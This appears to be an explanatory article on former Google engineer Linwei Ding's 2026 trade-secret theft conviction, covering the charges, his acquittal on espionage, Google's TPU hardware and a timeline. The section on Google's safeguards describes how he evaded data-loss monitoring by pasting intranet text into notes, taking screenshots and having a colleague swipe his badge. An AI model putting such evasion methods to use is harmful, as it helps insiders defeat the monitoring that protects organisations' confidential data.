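# The conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding for stealing AI trade secrets

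## Who Linwei Ding is and what he was convicted of

Linwei Ding is a former Google software engineer who stole trade secrets about the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its AI models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all the espionage counts on 20 August 2026, and on 1 September sentenced him for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology (Zhisuan), the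 start-up Ding founded in China while he still worked for Google, along with its investor, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus.

### Ding's career

Ding, who also goes by Leon, is a Chinese national and was 38 at the time of the trial. *The Moonlighter* (2026), a profile in The Wire China by a reporter who attended the trial, gives the fullest account of his earlier life. He was born in China, graduated from the Dalian Institute of Technology in 2010, moved to California at 23 and earned a master's degree at the University of Southern California. He then worked for Marvell Semiconductor, which designs chips, and Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software. In 2018 he bought a townhouse on the east side of San Francisco Bay. By 2020, The Wire China reports, he and his wife had a child and he was close to getting his green card, which grants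 permanent residence in the United States. His theft convictions are felonies, and he could lose the card because of them.

Ding started at Google on 13 May 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the charging document on which the case went to trial, he worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, particularly software that made graphics processing units (GPUs) work efficiently. GPUs are the most widely used kind of AI chip, and Google buys them from another company. Ding also worked with Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs itself.

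Ding's job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the data centres, from the hardware up to the AI models running on it, but not to take them away. In the employment agreement he signed in February 2019, he promised to hold Google's confidential information in strict confidence, use it only for Google's benefit, keep no copies after he left, and take no outside work that competed with Google's business.

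Breaking such promises can get an engineer fired or sued, but it is not in itself criminal, and the defence based its argument on that distinction. "You can be a bad employee," Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury. "That is not a crime." She accused Google and the prosecutors of turning company rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). To convict, the jury had to find that some of what Ding copied met a narrower legal test.

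### Trade secrets and the two crimes

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it does not have to be registered. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, and an owner who publishes it or fails to guard it loses that protection. Krsulich summarized the test for the jury by saying the information must be "secret, protected and valuable because it's secret."

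A lot of confidential material fails that test, such as a holiday rota that would be of no use to a competitor. Ding uploaded about 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors said that 105 of them contained trade secrets, so more than nine in ten were never the basis of a charge.

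Both crimes in the case fall under the federal Economic Espionage Act. For each, the prosecution must prove that there was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took it. The crimes differ in the intent the prosecution must also prove.

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The information | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it | A trade secret |
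| The act | Knowingly taking, copying or possessing it without permission | The same |
| Who is to benefit | Intent to bring an economic benefit to anyone other than the owner | Intent or knowledge that the act will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Harm to the owner | Intent or knowledge that the act will injure the owner | Not an element |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

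A foreign instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs, such as a state-owned company or a research institute. An ordinary private company in China does not qualify. Someone who steals a design to get rich with a private start-up in Shanghai commits theft of trade secrets. He also commits economic espionage only if he intends the theft to benefit the Chinese state or knows that it will.

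Before trial, Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. He refused. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that "the text requires no such government interaction," whatever the section's title may suggest. The prosecution therefore had to prove what Ding himself intended or knew, but not that anyone in Beijing had asked for Google's documents or received them. In August 2026, Chhabria held that the evidence could not convince a rational jury of that intent or knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

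The theft and espionage charges against Ding differed in more than the link to a foreign state. The theft counts required proof that he meant someone other than Google to profit and that he knew or intended that Google would be harmed, neither of which the espionage counts required. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* treats the foreign link as the only difference, which is right for the outcome of this case but a little loose as a description of the law.

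### How four charges became fourteen

On 5 March 2024 a federal grand jury returned the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), which charged Ding only with theft of trade secrets, in four counts. Two counts concerned versions 4 and 6 of the TPU, one concerned Google's GPU systems, and one concerned its cluster management system, the software that assigns work across thousands of connected chips so they act as one supercomputer. At that stage prosecutors alleged the theft of more than 500 confidential files. The charges and Ding's arrest in Newark, California, became public the next day, as Tucker (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*.

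Eleven months later, on 4 February 2025, the grand jury replaced that document with the superseding indictment, which doubled the file count to more than 1,000. Prosecutors regrouped the material into seven categories of secrets, covering Google's chips, the machines and software built around them, and a custom network card. They charged each category twice, once as theft (counts one to seven) and once as economic espionage (counts eight to fourteen).

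In 2024, Ding was charged with four counts, none of them for espionage. The Justice Department's February 2025 announcement, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, describes the increase to fourteen. Some reports combine the two indictments. Courthouse News, for example, wrote that prosecutors charged him in 2024 with seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

In the 2025 document, prosecutors had to add a passage on Ding's intent to benefit the Chinese government. It rests on a presentation for Zhisuan that cited Chinese national AI policies, an application to a talent programme in Shanghai (a government scheme that offers money or facilities to people who bring expertise from abroad), and an internal memo about selling to state-controlled customers. The earliest of these dates from 17 November 2023, but the espionage counts cover the same dates as the theft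 counts, which end on 17 April 2023. Prosecutors were therefore offering documents from late 2023 as evidence of what Ding had been thinking at least seven months earlier. The judge returned to this gap after the trial.

### The verdict and the claim of a "first-ever" conviction

The jury deliberated for less than three hours before convicting Ding on every count, The Wire China reports. The maximum sentences add up to 175 years in prison, or 70 without the espionage counts, though judges usually let such terms run at the same time.

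The day after the verdict, the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quoted Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, calling it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges." The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, repeated the claim within days in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

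The claim that this was a first conviction applies only to AI-related economic espionage. A federal jury had convicted a man named Liew and the company USAPTI under the same act in March 2014, according to JD Supra. The law firm Dechert describes theirs as the first jury conviction for economic espionage of any kind in *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*. The narrower claim about AI held for less than seven months, until Chhabria acquitted Ding on the espionage counts in August.

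Rozhavsky and the think tank also wrote that Ding had stolen "on behalf of" the Chinese government. That claim went beyond the verdict even in January, because the jury did not have to find that Ding was acting for anyone in the Chinese state.

Chhabria's ruling was a judgment of acquittal, meaning he decided that no reasonable jury could have found an element of the crime proved. The Next Web calls this standard demanding. Because he ruled after the verdict, prosecutors can appeal, and if they win, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

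### Timeline

Prosecutors give most of the dates up to January 2024 in the superseding indictment.

- 21 May 2022: Ding makes his first upload of Google documents to a personal cloud account.
- 13 June 2022: The chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a Chinese start-up, begins emailing him about a post as its chief technology officer.
- 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023: Ding stays in China, where from December he meets investors on Rongshu's behalf.
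- 2 May 2023: The uploads end. (In its summary of the trial evidence the Justice Department put the end in April.)
- 30 May 2023: Ding, by now acting as chief executive of Zhisuan, applies to MiraclePlus for a place in its programme.
- 24 November 2023: He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, four days after signing over a 7 percent stake to a MiraclePlus affiliate.
- 8 December 2023: A Google investigator asks him about a new batch of uploads. Ding signs a statement that he has deleted all the Google information he held.
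- December 2023: Less than two weeks before resigning, he downloads the stolen documents from the cloud account to his own computer.
- 26 December 2023: He resigns.
- 29 December 2023: Google learns of the Beijing pitch and cuts off his network access.
- 6 January 2024: The FBI searches his home, the day before he is due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.
- 5 March 2024: A grand jury indicts him on four counts of theft.
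- 4 February 2025: The superseding indictment raises the total to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.
- 12 January 2026: The trial opens in San Francisco.
- 29 January 2026: The jury convicts on all 14 counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) reported that day.
- 12 May 2026: At a hearing on Ding's request to overturn the verdict, Chhabria tells prosecutors that he is sceptical of the espionage charges.
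- 15 June 2026: The case log in Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that Chhabria has refused a new trial over the defence's complaint that prosecutors kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.
- 29 June 2026: He turns down Ding's bid for an acquittal or a new trial, but puts off deciding whether the government proved intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).
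- 20 August 2026: He acquits Ding of all seven espionage counts and lets the seven theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.
- 1 September 2026: He sentences Ding to a year in prison less one day, a term that Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported along with two years of supervised release.
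- 19 October 2026: The United States imposes the sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and the three linked entities. The Treasury's sanctions office publishes the terms in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

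## What the stolen documents described

News reports and court papers give different sizes for the theft because some figures cover everything Ding uploaded and others cover only the material that prosecutors said contained trade secrets. Ding uploaded about 1,255 documents totaling 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents and 2,425 of the pages contained trade secrets, or 8 percent of the documents and about 17 percent of the pages. Those 105 documents averaged at least 23 pages each, compared with about ten for the rest.

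After the verdict, the Justice Department cited "more than two thousand pages" of trade secrets, which fits the figure of 2,425. Some other numbers are mistakes. Bloomberg Government reported from the opening day that Ding had transferred over 14,000 files, but other accounts say pages. Ding's lawyer told the jury that the government alleged 105 trade secrets, but prosecutors had charged seven categories of secrets across 105 documents. None of the totals includes the 66 files that Ding uploaded to a second personal account in December 2023, an upload that first drew Google's attention.

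The figure of 105 also comes from the prosecution. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were trade secrets Ding stole.

### How an AI supercomputer works

Google's engineers have published the outline of these machines. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) described a version that Google had been running since 2020. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the versions before and after it. The TPU v4 is a good example because it is one of the two versions that prosecutors named in the first indictment.

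A neural network consists mostly of large grids of numbers, or matrices, and a TPU spends most of its time multiplying them. It does this in squares of 128 by 128 cells, each with a small multiplier and adder. Each cell uses the numbers it receives and passes them to the next, so the chip does not have to go back to memory for every calculation. One square performs 32,768 operations per tick of the chip's clock. A TPU v4 has eight squares, divided between two processors called TensorCores, and can perform up to 275 trillion operations a second.

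The chip has three other main components. SparseCores look up entries in very large tables, which models that rank adverts or recommend videos use to represent words and users. High-bandwidth memory, in stacks beside the processor, holds 32 gigabytes and delivers 1,200 gigabytes a second. The inter-chip interconnect carries data directly from one TPU to another.

Four TPUs sit on one liquid-cooled board and share a host computer that has an ordinary processor. A rack holds sixteen boards, or 64 chips, which Google wires as a cube with four chips along each edge. Sixty-four racks make the full supercomputer of 4,096 chips. Every chip has six links, one to each neighbour in three dimensions, and the links at the outer faces wrap round to the opposite side, so no chip is at an edge of the network.

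Data travels between racks as light, through 48 switches containing tiny movable mirrors. Google can tilt the mirrors to change how the racks are connected in milliseconds, without recabling. This matters because a training job normally needs all of its chips at once, and a 4,096-chip machine has 1,024 host computers. If each host worked 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working together only 36 percent of the time. The switches let Google replace a rack that has a broken host with a spare.

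Google buys the chips for its GPU systems but designs the machines that hold them, as well as the power, cooling and networking needed to connect thousands of them. The networking uses SmartNICs, which take over work that occupies part of the main processor's time in an ordinary server. Google's version includes a chip component that the company designed to move large amounts of data over large networks with little delay.

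Several layers of software run on top of the hardware. The lowest layer controls a single chip, including when data moves between its memory and its processors. Another coordinates the exchange of data between chips. The cluster management system, which the Justice Department describes as the "brain" of the data centres, assigns jobs to chips and sets their order. Its task depends heavily on the hardware. On the TPU v3, software placing a 256-chip job had to find 256 idle chips next to each other. On the TPU v4, it can use any four idle racks, because the mirrors will connect them.

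### Why one chip is not enough

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is small by current standards but far too big for one TPU v4 chip. Its 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing them takes eleven chips. Training needs more memory because the system must also store a correction for each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 2,800 gigabytes, or more than 80 chips.

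Time is a harder limit than memory. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, the figure Jouppi and colleagues use in their 2026 paper. One TPU v4 running at peak speed would need 36 years to do that many. If the work were divided perfectly among 4,096 chips, it would take a little over three days. Google's 2023 paper reports that a large language model trains at about 60 percent of the machine's peak speed, and at that rate the work would take five or six days.

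Those estimates assume that the chips spend little time waiting for each other, but a single step of the calculation shows how easily they could be delayed. GPT-3 repeatedly multiplies a list of 12,288 numbers by a grid of 12,288 by 12,288. Each multiplication takes about 302 million operations, which one TPU v4 at peak speed does in 1.1 microseconds. If 64 chips each take a slice of the grid, each finishes its share in 0.017 microseconds. But each chip then has only 192 of the 12,288 results, and it may need all of them for the next step.

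To collect the missing results, a chip must receive about 24,000 bytes. With all six links running at their full speed of 50 gigabytes a second each, that takes 0.08 microseconds, almost five times as long as the calculation itself. The 64 chips together are therefore only about 11 times as fast as one chip. If the links were ten times slower, the 64 chips would be only a third faster than one.

Real training jobs do better than this, because chips can send one set of results while they compute the next, and because engineers can choose where to cut the model. Jouppi and colleagues list three basic ways in the 2023 paper:

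- Data parallelism: each chip works on different training examples, and the chips then share the corrections they have calculated.
- Model parallelism: several chips divide up a single large matrix calculation, as in the example above.
- Pipeline parallelism: each chip handles some of the model's layers and passes its results on to the chip with the next ones.

Engineers usually combine these and also choose the shape of the block of chips. With 512 chips, a 4×4×32 block may suit pipeline parallelism better than an 8×8×8 cube. In Google's tests, changing both the chip arrangement and the model's settings made training 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast on the same hardware. Much of an AI supercomputer's value comes from choices like these, which engineers can write down.

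### The seven categories

Ding's seven theft convictions, which still stand, correspond to the seven categories of secrets in the superseding indictment.

| Category | Part of the supercomputer | What the documents covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TPU chip | Instruction sets, protocols, specifications and implementation details for the TensorCore, SparseCore, memory interface and links between chips |
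| 2 | TPU chips, machines and systems | Design, performance and operation |
| 3 | TPU software | Design of the software that runs a TPU, lets TPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 4 | GPU machines and systems | Design, performance and operation of the machines Google builds around the GPUs it buys |
| 5 | GPU software | Design of the software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
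| 6 | SmartNIC hardware | Specifications for Google's own chip component on the card |
| 7 | SmartNIC software | Design of the software for high-performance and cloud networking on the card |

The first indictment had a separate count for the cluster management system. None of the seven later categories mentions the system by name, but categories 3 and 5 include software that does the same kind of work, assigning groups of chips to jobs. The 2025 categories also refer to Google's TPU chips without the version numbers that the Justice Department gave in 2024.

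Category 1 goes well beyond what Google has published. The 2023 paper reports that a TPU v4 has SparseCores and outlines what they do. An engineer building a compatible chip, or writing low-level software for one, would also need the instruction set (the exact list of commands the chip accepts) and the protocols by which chips exchange data. The defence told the jury that Google's patents already disclosed some of the information in the 105 documents. The jury had to decide whether, legally, enough of it remained secret.

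All seven categories concern infrastructure. None covers a trained model's weights, the final values of its parameters. Someone who copies a model's weights can run that model straight away on rented chips, without paying to train it. Ding's documents instead described the equipment Google uses to train models such as Gemini, and nobody could run Gemini with them. The categories don't include training data either, and for software they list design documents, not source code.

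The roughly 1,150 documents outside the charges may have covered other subjects, since Ding could also read confidential material about Google's AI models. But prosecutors did not charge him with stealing a model, and reports that he took "AI secrets" can give the impression that he stole one.

### Could anyone have built the system from them?

Prosecutors called several witnesses to show that the material was valuable. On 16 January they questioned one of them, a computer science professor from MIT (Eslinger, 2026, *Stolen Google AI Info Valuable To Rivals And China, Jury Told*). Four days later a government expert testified that the technology was extremely valuable to competitors and not publicly available (Miller, 2026, *Google data center technology extremely valuable, not public, US jury told*). In her closing argument, prosecutor Molly Priedeman summed up the expert evidence by saying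 that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer. She said Google had spent over ten years and millions of dollars on it.

Steve Novak, a principal engineer at Bay2Sierra Silicon Service, testified for the defence. After reviewing the 105 documents, he told the jury that he found it "very implausible that someone could replicate the whole system, or parts of the system." Miller (2026) reports in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* that he said some of the information would be valuable to competitors, but Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* that he saw minimal value in the documents. Both could be fair summaries if he thought that few parts were useful.

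Most of this testimony is compatible, because a company can save years of design work and still be unable to build the machine. The law required prosecutors to show that the information had value because it was secret, not that anyone could rebuild Google's system. Even if Novak was right about replication, that would not be enough to acquit Ding of theft.

Internal documents can reveal how a company answered its design questions. When Google planned the TPU v4, its engineers had to decide how many chips to wire together electrically before switching to optical links. A cube was the best shape, which suggested either 64 chips or 512. They chose 64 because that number fits in one rack with its host computers. Google has since published that answer. A rival with the internal documents would presumably get many more like it, along with figures showing how well each choice performed, and could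 avoid trying many designs that don't work.

A TPU v4 combines a custom processor with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. To manufacture a copy, a company with a description of the chip would still need a factory willing to make the processor and a supplier for the memory. Google takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy a chip. Software is easier to copy from a description, but engineers still have to write it, test it and use it to keep thousands of chips running.

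Zhisuan had few of the resources this required. Ding hired two full-time employees and a part-timer who helped with finances and marketing, and MiraclePlus's standard investment was $300,000. Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that Google's technology was valuable because the company had put billions of dollars into infrastructure. She compared the documents to "a single puzzle piece out of a complex puzzle."

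This argument is strongest for the TPU categories, because anyone copying the chip would need a factory to make it. Ding may have been interested in making chips too. The Justice Department said the trial evidence showed that he intended to collaborate on research and development of custom machine learning chips. But the product he pitched for Zhisuan was a cluster management system, which a company can run on chips it buys from someone else. The documents on GPU machines and software in categories 4 and 5 would have been the most relevant to that product. For those documents, Novak's claim that nobody could replicate even parts of the system seems harder to defend, because a small team could plausibly reuse a scheduling method or a way of routing data between GPUs.

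Google designed its software and hardware to work together, so some of its knowledge would be of limited use elsewhere. According to Ding's recruiter, a Chinese company that interviewed him before he found Rongshu worried that a Google employee might not adapt well to another company, because Google's infrastructure was mostly built in-house and highly integrated.

In August 2026, Ding's lawyers cited an earlier finding by Chhabria that he had never used the documents to build a product and appeared incapable of getting his start-up going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). That finding doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns a company with three employees. A large Chinese chip designer or cloud company, with its own engineers and budget, could have got much more out of the same pages, but there is no public evidence that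 one received them.

### How far the material has aged

The documents covered both current and future equipment. When Ding was uploading them, the TPU v4 had been in service for about two years, and version 6 was still unannounced. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) gives 2024 as the year Google presented version 6, under the name Trillium. Details of that chip would have been among the most time-sensitive material in the collection for a competitor.

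That advantage has gone, as Google has since replaced Trillium at the top of its range with a seventh generation, Ironwood, which became generally available in late 2025. Google has also announced an eighth generation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it comes as separate chips for training and for running models. The table uses figures from the 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, who leave out Trillium because Google designed it mainly for running models.

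| | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) | Ironwood compared with v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 275 | 459 | 2,307 | 8.4 times |
| Memory per chip (GB) | 32 | 96 | 192 | 6 times |
| Memory speed (GB per second) | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 | 6.1 times |
| Speed of each link between chips (GB per second) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 2 times |
| Chips in one supercomputer | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 | 2.3 times |

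A full Ironwood supercomputer is about 19 times as fast as a full TPU v4 machine in 16-bit arithmetic. Anyone who built an exact copy of the v4 system today from the stolen specifications would have a machine that Google surpassed years ago.

The design principles have lasted much better than the numbers. According to the 2026 paper, a block diagram of the TPU v2 from 2017 still fits every training TPU up to Ironwood, and Google has mostly added more and bigger versions of the same parts. An engineer who knew the v4's internals would therefore find much of Ironwood familiar. The design has also remained useful as the workload changed. In October 2022, Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, took up 57 percent of the training on TPU v4s. By 2026 they made up 74 percent of Google's workload on training TPUs. SparseCores, which Google first built for recommendation models,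 now also handle some communication between chips.

Knowledge of how to manage communication between chips may even have become more valuable, because calculation speed per chip has risen more than eightfold since the TPU v4, while link speed has only doubled. A TPU v4 can perform about 1,800 operations in the time it takes to send a single two-byte number over its six links. Ironwood can perform about 7,700, so a badly divided training job wastes far more of the chip's capacity than it used to.

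Google has also published some of the secrets itself. It first disclosed the SparseCore in April 2023, the last month of the period covered by the charges, and described the optical switches in the same paper. Three years later, its engineers wrote that, to their knowledge, both were still unique to TPUs. The public description has not led other chipmakers to build the same thing, though they may prefer different designs.

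## How the documents were taken and how Google found out

Ding's job gave him access to the documents, so he only had to upload copies to an account that Google did not control. He did this for almost a year without anyone stopping him. Google found out nearly eight months after the last of those uploads, when someone outside the company reported his presentation in Beijing.

### From work notes to a personal account

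From his first day in 2019, Ding kept notes in Apple's Notes app on his Google-issued MacBook, The Wire China reports. Some were personal, including a summary of a self-help book. For technical subjects, he copied text or took screenshots from Moma, Google's confidential intranet, and saved them in a note.

At that point the copies were still on a Google laptop. The habit began three years before the first upload, which gives some support to the defence's argument that Ding took notes to remember his work. It does not explain why he wanted them outside Google. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 files from the application into PDFs and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal Gmail account. He uploaded more in June and July. The Wire China puts the total from May to July at nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 behind the charges.

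On the trial's opening day, Bloomberg Government reported, prosecutors described a second batch of trade secret documents in 2023, around the time Ding was starting a new company with Rongshu's chief executive. In her closing argument, prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors in China asked for more technical detail. One venture capital firm complained in April 2023 that his pitch lacked such detail. The timing fits her account, but according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the trade secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them.

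The uploads continued until 2 May 2023, but the charges cover a slightly shorter period. For six of the seven categories of trade secrets, the Justice Department's superseding indictment covers 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023. For the seventh, GPU software, the period starts on 3 June 2022 and has the same end date. This is most likely because Ding uploaded the 105 documents between those dates and prosecutors regarded what he took before and after as confidential but not as trade secrets. If so, The Wire China dates his first theft of trade secrets slightly too early, to 21 May 2022.

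Ding uploaded the documents to his personal Google Drive account, though some reports from the trial say he uploaded them to his personal computer. He copied them to the computer only in December 2023, and the judge later had to consider whether that download was a new crime. Before the download, the documents were still on Google's servers. They were stored there as a customer's private files, so the FBI needed a search warrant to read them.

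Ding also uploaded a video from his work computer on 19 August 2023, after the period covered by the charges. He let anyone with the link view it, and an executive at MiraclePlus watched it three days later. Prosecutors said it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. Google's records of his laptop's activity included both the upload and the viewing, but nobody at Google acted on them at the time.

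### Why Google's safeguards failed

To prove theft, prosecutors had to show that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so they described those measures at length in the superseding indictment. Google had guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors. It identified every device before allowing it onto the network and required employees to log in with two-factor authentication. These measures mainly protect against outsiders, so for employees like Ding, Google relied on access limits, contracts, training, monitoring of outgoing files and checks on where its staff were.

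Google restricted sensitive documents, including those in the seven categories, to employees whose work related to them, and Ding was one of those employees. The limits may have been looser than prosecutors suggested. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), his lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. They also said that some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice and that Google had marked a picture of a cartoon "Confidential". The jury had to decide whether such measures were legally reasonable.

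**Contracts and training.** Ding signed an employment agreement and, on his second day, Google's code of conduct, in which he promised to take steps to protect its trade secrets. Google also trained its staff in information security when they joined and periodically afterwards. These measures can prevent mistakes, but Ding seems to have understood the basic rule. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him on the messaging service WeChat to tell colleagues about Moma, and asked whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding answered that the documents were subject to them, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. He had been uploading documents for three months by then.

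**Monitoring of outgoing files.** Google used data loss prevention software, which records transfers out of a company's network and checks for signs that a file is confidential. Its program, WebProtect, relied partly on information attached to a document. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated Ding, gave the jury two examples: identifiers of the document's authors and the internal folder it came from. Ding left that information behind when he pasted the contents into Notes, so WebProtect detected only a new PDF, made on his laptop, with no connection to the original. The jury heard this explanation on the second day of the trial, as Eslinger reported in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (2026).

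Ding's thousands of screenshots probably made detection even harder, because a program has to convert a picture into text before it can search for words in it. Prosecutors told the jury that he had bypassed the monitoring system. He may have avoided detection partly by luck, though, since he was pasting material into Notes long before he began uploading it.

Google's witnesses also testified that the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. They said another system, called Santa because it shows whether a computer is being naughty or nice, captures about 3 trillion data points a day. During the 346 days of Ding's uploads, the first system would have recorded about two billion events, and fewer than one in a million would have been his documents if each counted as one event.

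No security team could read that much, but software could have counted the files each employee uploaded instead of checking where each file came from. Ding, who had access to confidential chip designs, had sent 129 PDFs to a personal account in one day. A rule based on the number of files would have caught this even if every file looked harmless, although it would also have flagged employees backing up family photos. Google already had the data for such a rule. When its investigators searched Ding's network history in December 2023, they found uploads going back to May 2022.

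Google compared the location of an employee's internet address with the place where the employee had last used their badge to open a door. If the two did not match, the system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google also told employees to report remote work from abroad, and automatically limited network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China.

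Ding created the kind of mismatch this system was meant to detect. Before leaving for China in late 2023, he gave his badge to an intern who had worked for him and asked her to swipe it from time to time. Surveillance footage showed her doing so on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The Wire China reports that Google should have known where he was from his laptop's internet address but failed to flag the discrepancy. The false badge records should have made Ding easier to catch, because they gave the system a second location to compare with the laptop's.

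The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up. She also said it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for each other after Google began requiring them to return to the office in 2023. If so, Google's badge records were unreliable for other employees too, and its security staff may have had many harmless mismatches to check.

The limits on access from China did not stop him either. On 2 December 2023, he uploaded files from Google's network to a second personal account while in China. He had also spent almost five months there the previous winter, in the middle of the charged period. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether Google knew about that stay.

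### December 2023

The upload of 2 December was the first that Google investigated. It consisted of only 66 files, about half as many as Ding had uploaded on the first day in 2022. But some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he was planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark, that Ding looked slightly dishevelled and was putting on his glasses, and that he did not seem to be in the office. The intern swiped Ding's badge at the office that day, so the door records would have shown Ding there, contrary to what Fuller saw.

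Ding told Fuller he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He said he was not looking for another job and did not have one. Two weeks earlier, he had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing.

Fuller then had Ding sign what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit. In it, Ding said he had searched all his devices, accounts and documents for non-public information from his job and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies." He also promised never to use or disclose such information, and Fuller closed the case.

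The statement was false because Ding's first personal account still held more than 1,000 confidential files. Google could not look inside that account, but it could search its own logs for earlier uploads. Fuller was investigating 66 files and had an explanation for them. A search of Ding's history then would probably have uncovered the whole theft three weeks earlier, before he made another copy.

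On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January. At about this time he also downloaded the stolen documents from the cloud account to his own computer, a personal laptop according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department has said only that the download came less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts it on 13 December or later, at least five days after he signed the affidavit. Google's monitoring of its employees' devices could not detect the download, because Ding moved the files from a personal account to a personal computer.

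Ding returned to California in late December and on the 26th emailed his manager to resign, giving 5 January as his last day. On the 28th he tried to open several internal documents on Moma, but Google's access limits blocked him from some of them.

Late that night, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation at the MiraclePlus event. The tipster's identity is not publicly known. Prosecutors date the discovery to "on or about" 29 December, while The Wire China, in a detailed account, reports that the tip came the night before. About an hour after the tip, Google's security team suspended Ding's access to the intranet.

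The Wire China reconstructs the next morning from Google's records. At 7:30 Ding entered the campus in Sunnyvale, California, with a guest badge and repeatedly tried to log in to the network. At about 8:00 he began deleting the PDFs he had exported from Notes, then emptied the laptop's trash folder. He also deleted Voicemod, a voice-changing program that prosecutors connected to his application to MiraclePlus. About half an hour later Google locked the laptop remotely, and Ding left. He emailed his supervisor from his personal account, saying that there must have been some mistake and asking for help restoring his access.

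Google had cut off Ding's intranet access overnight but left his laptop usable, which gave him time to delete the files. However, Google's logs recorded both the earlier uploads and the deletion, and the PDFs were still in his cloud account. Investigators reviewing the laptop's activity saw that many of the uploaded files had names matching Google's internal code names for its most advanced AI chips. They also watched footage from the entrance to his building and discovered the badge arrangement.

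Google's security staff collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The company referred the case to the FBI the next day.

### The FBI search and the excluded interview

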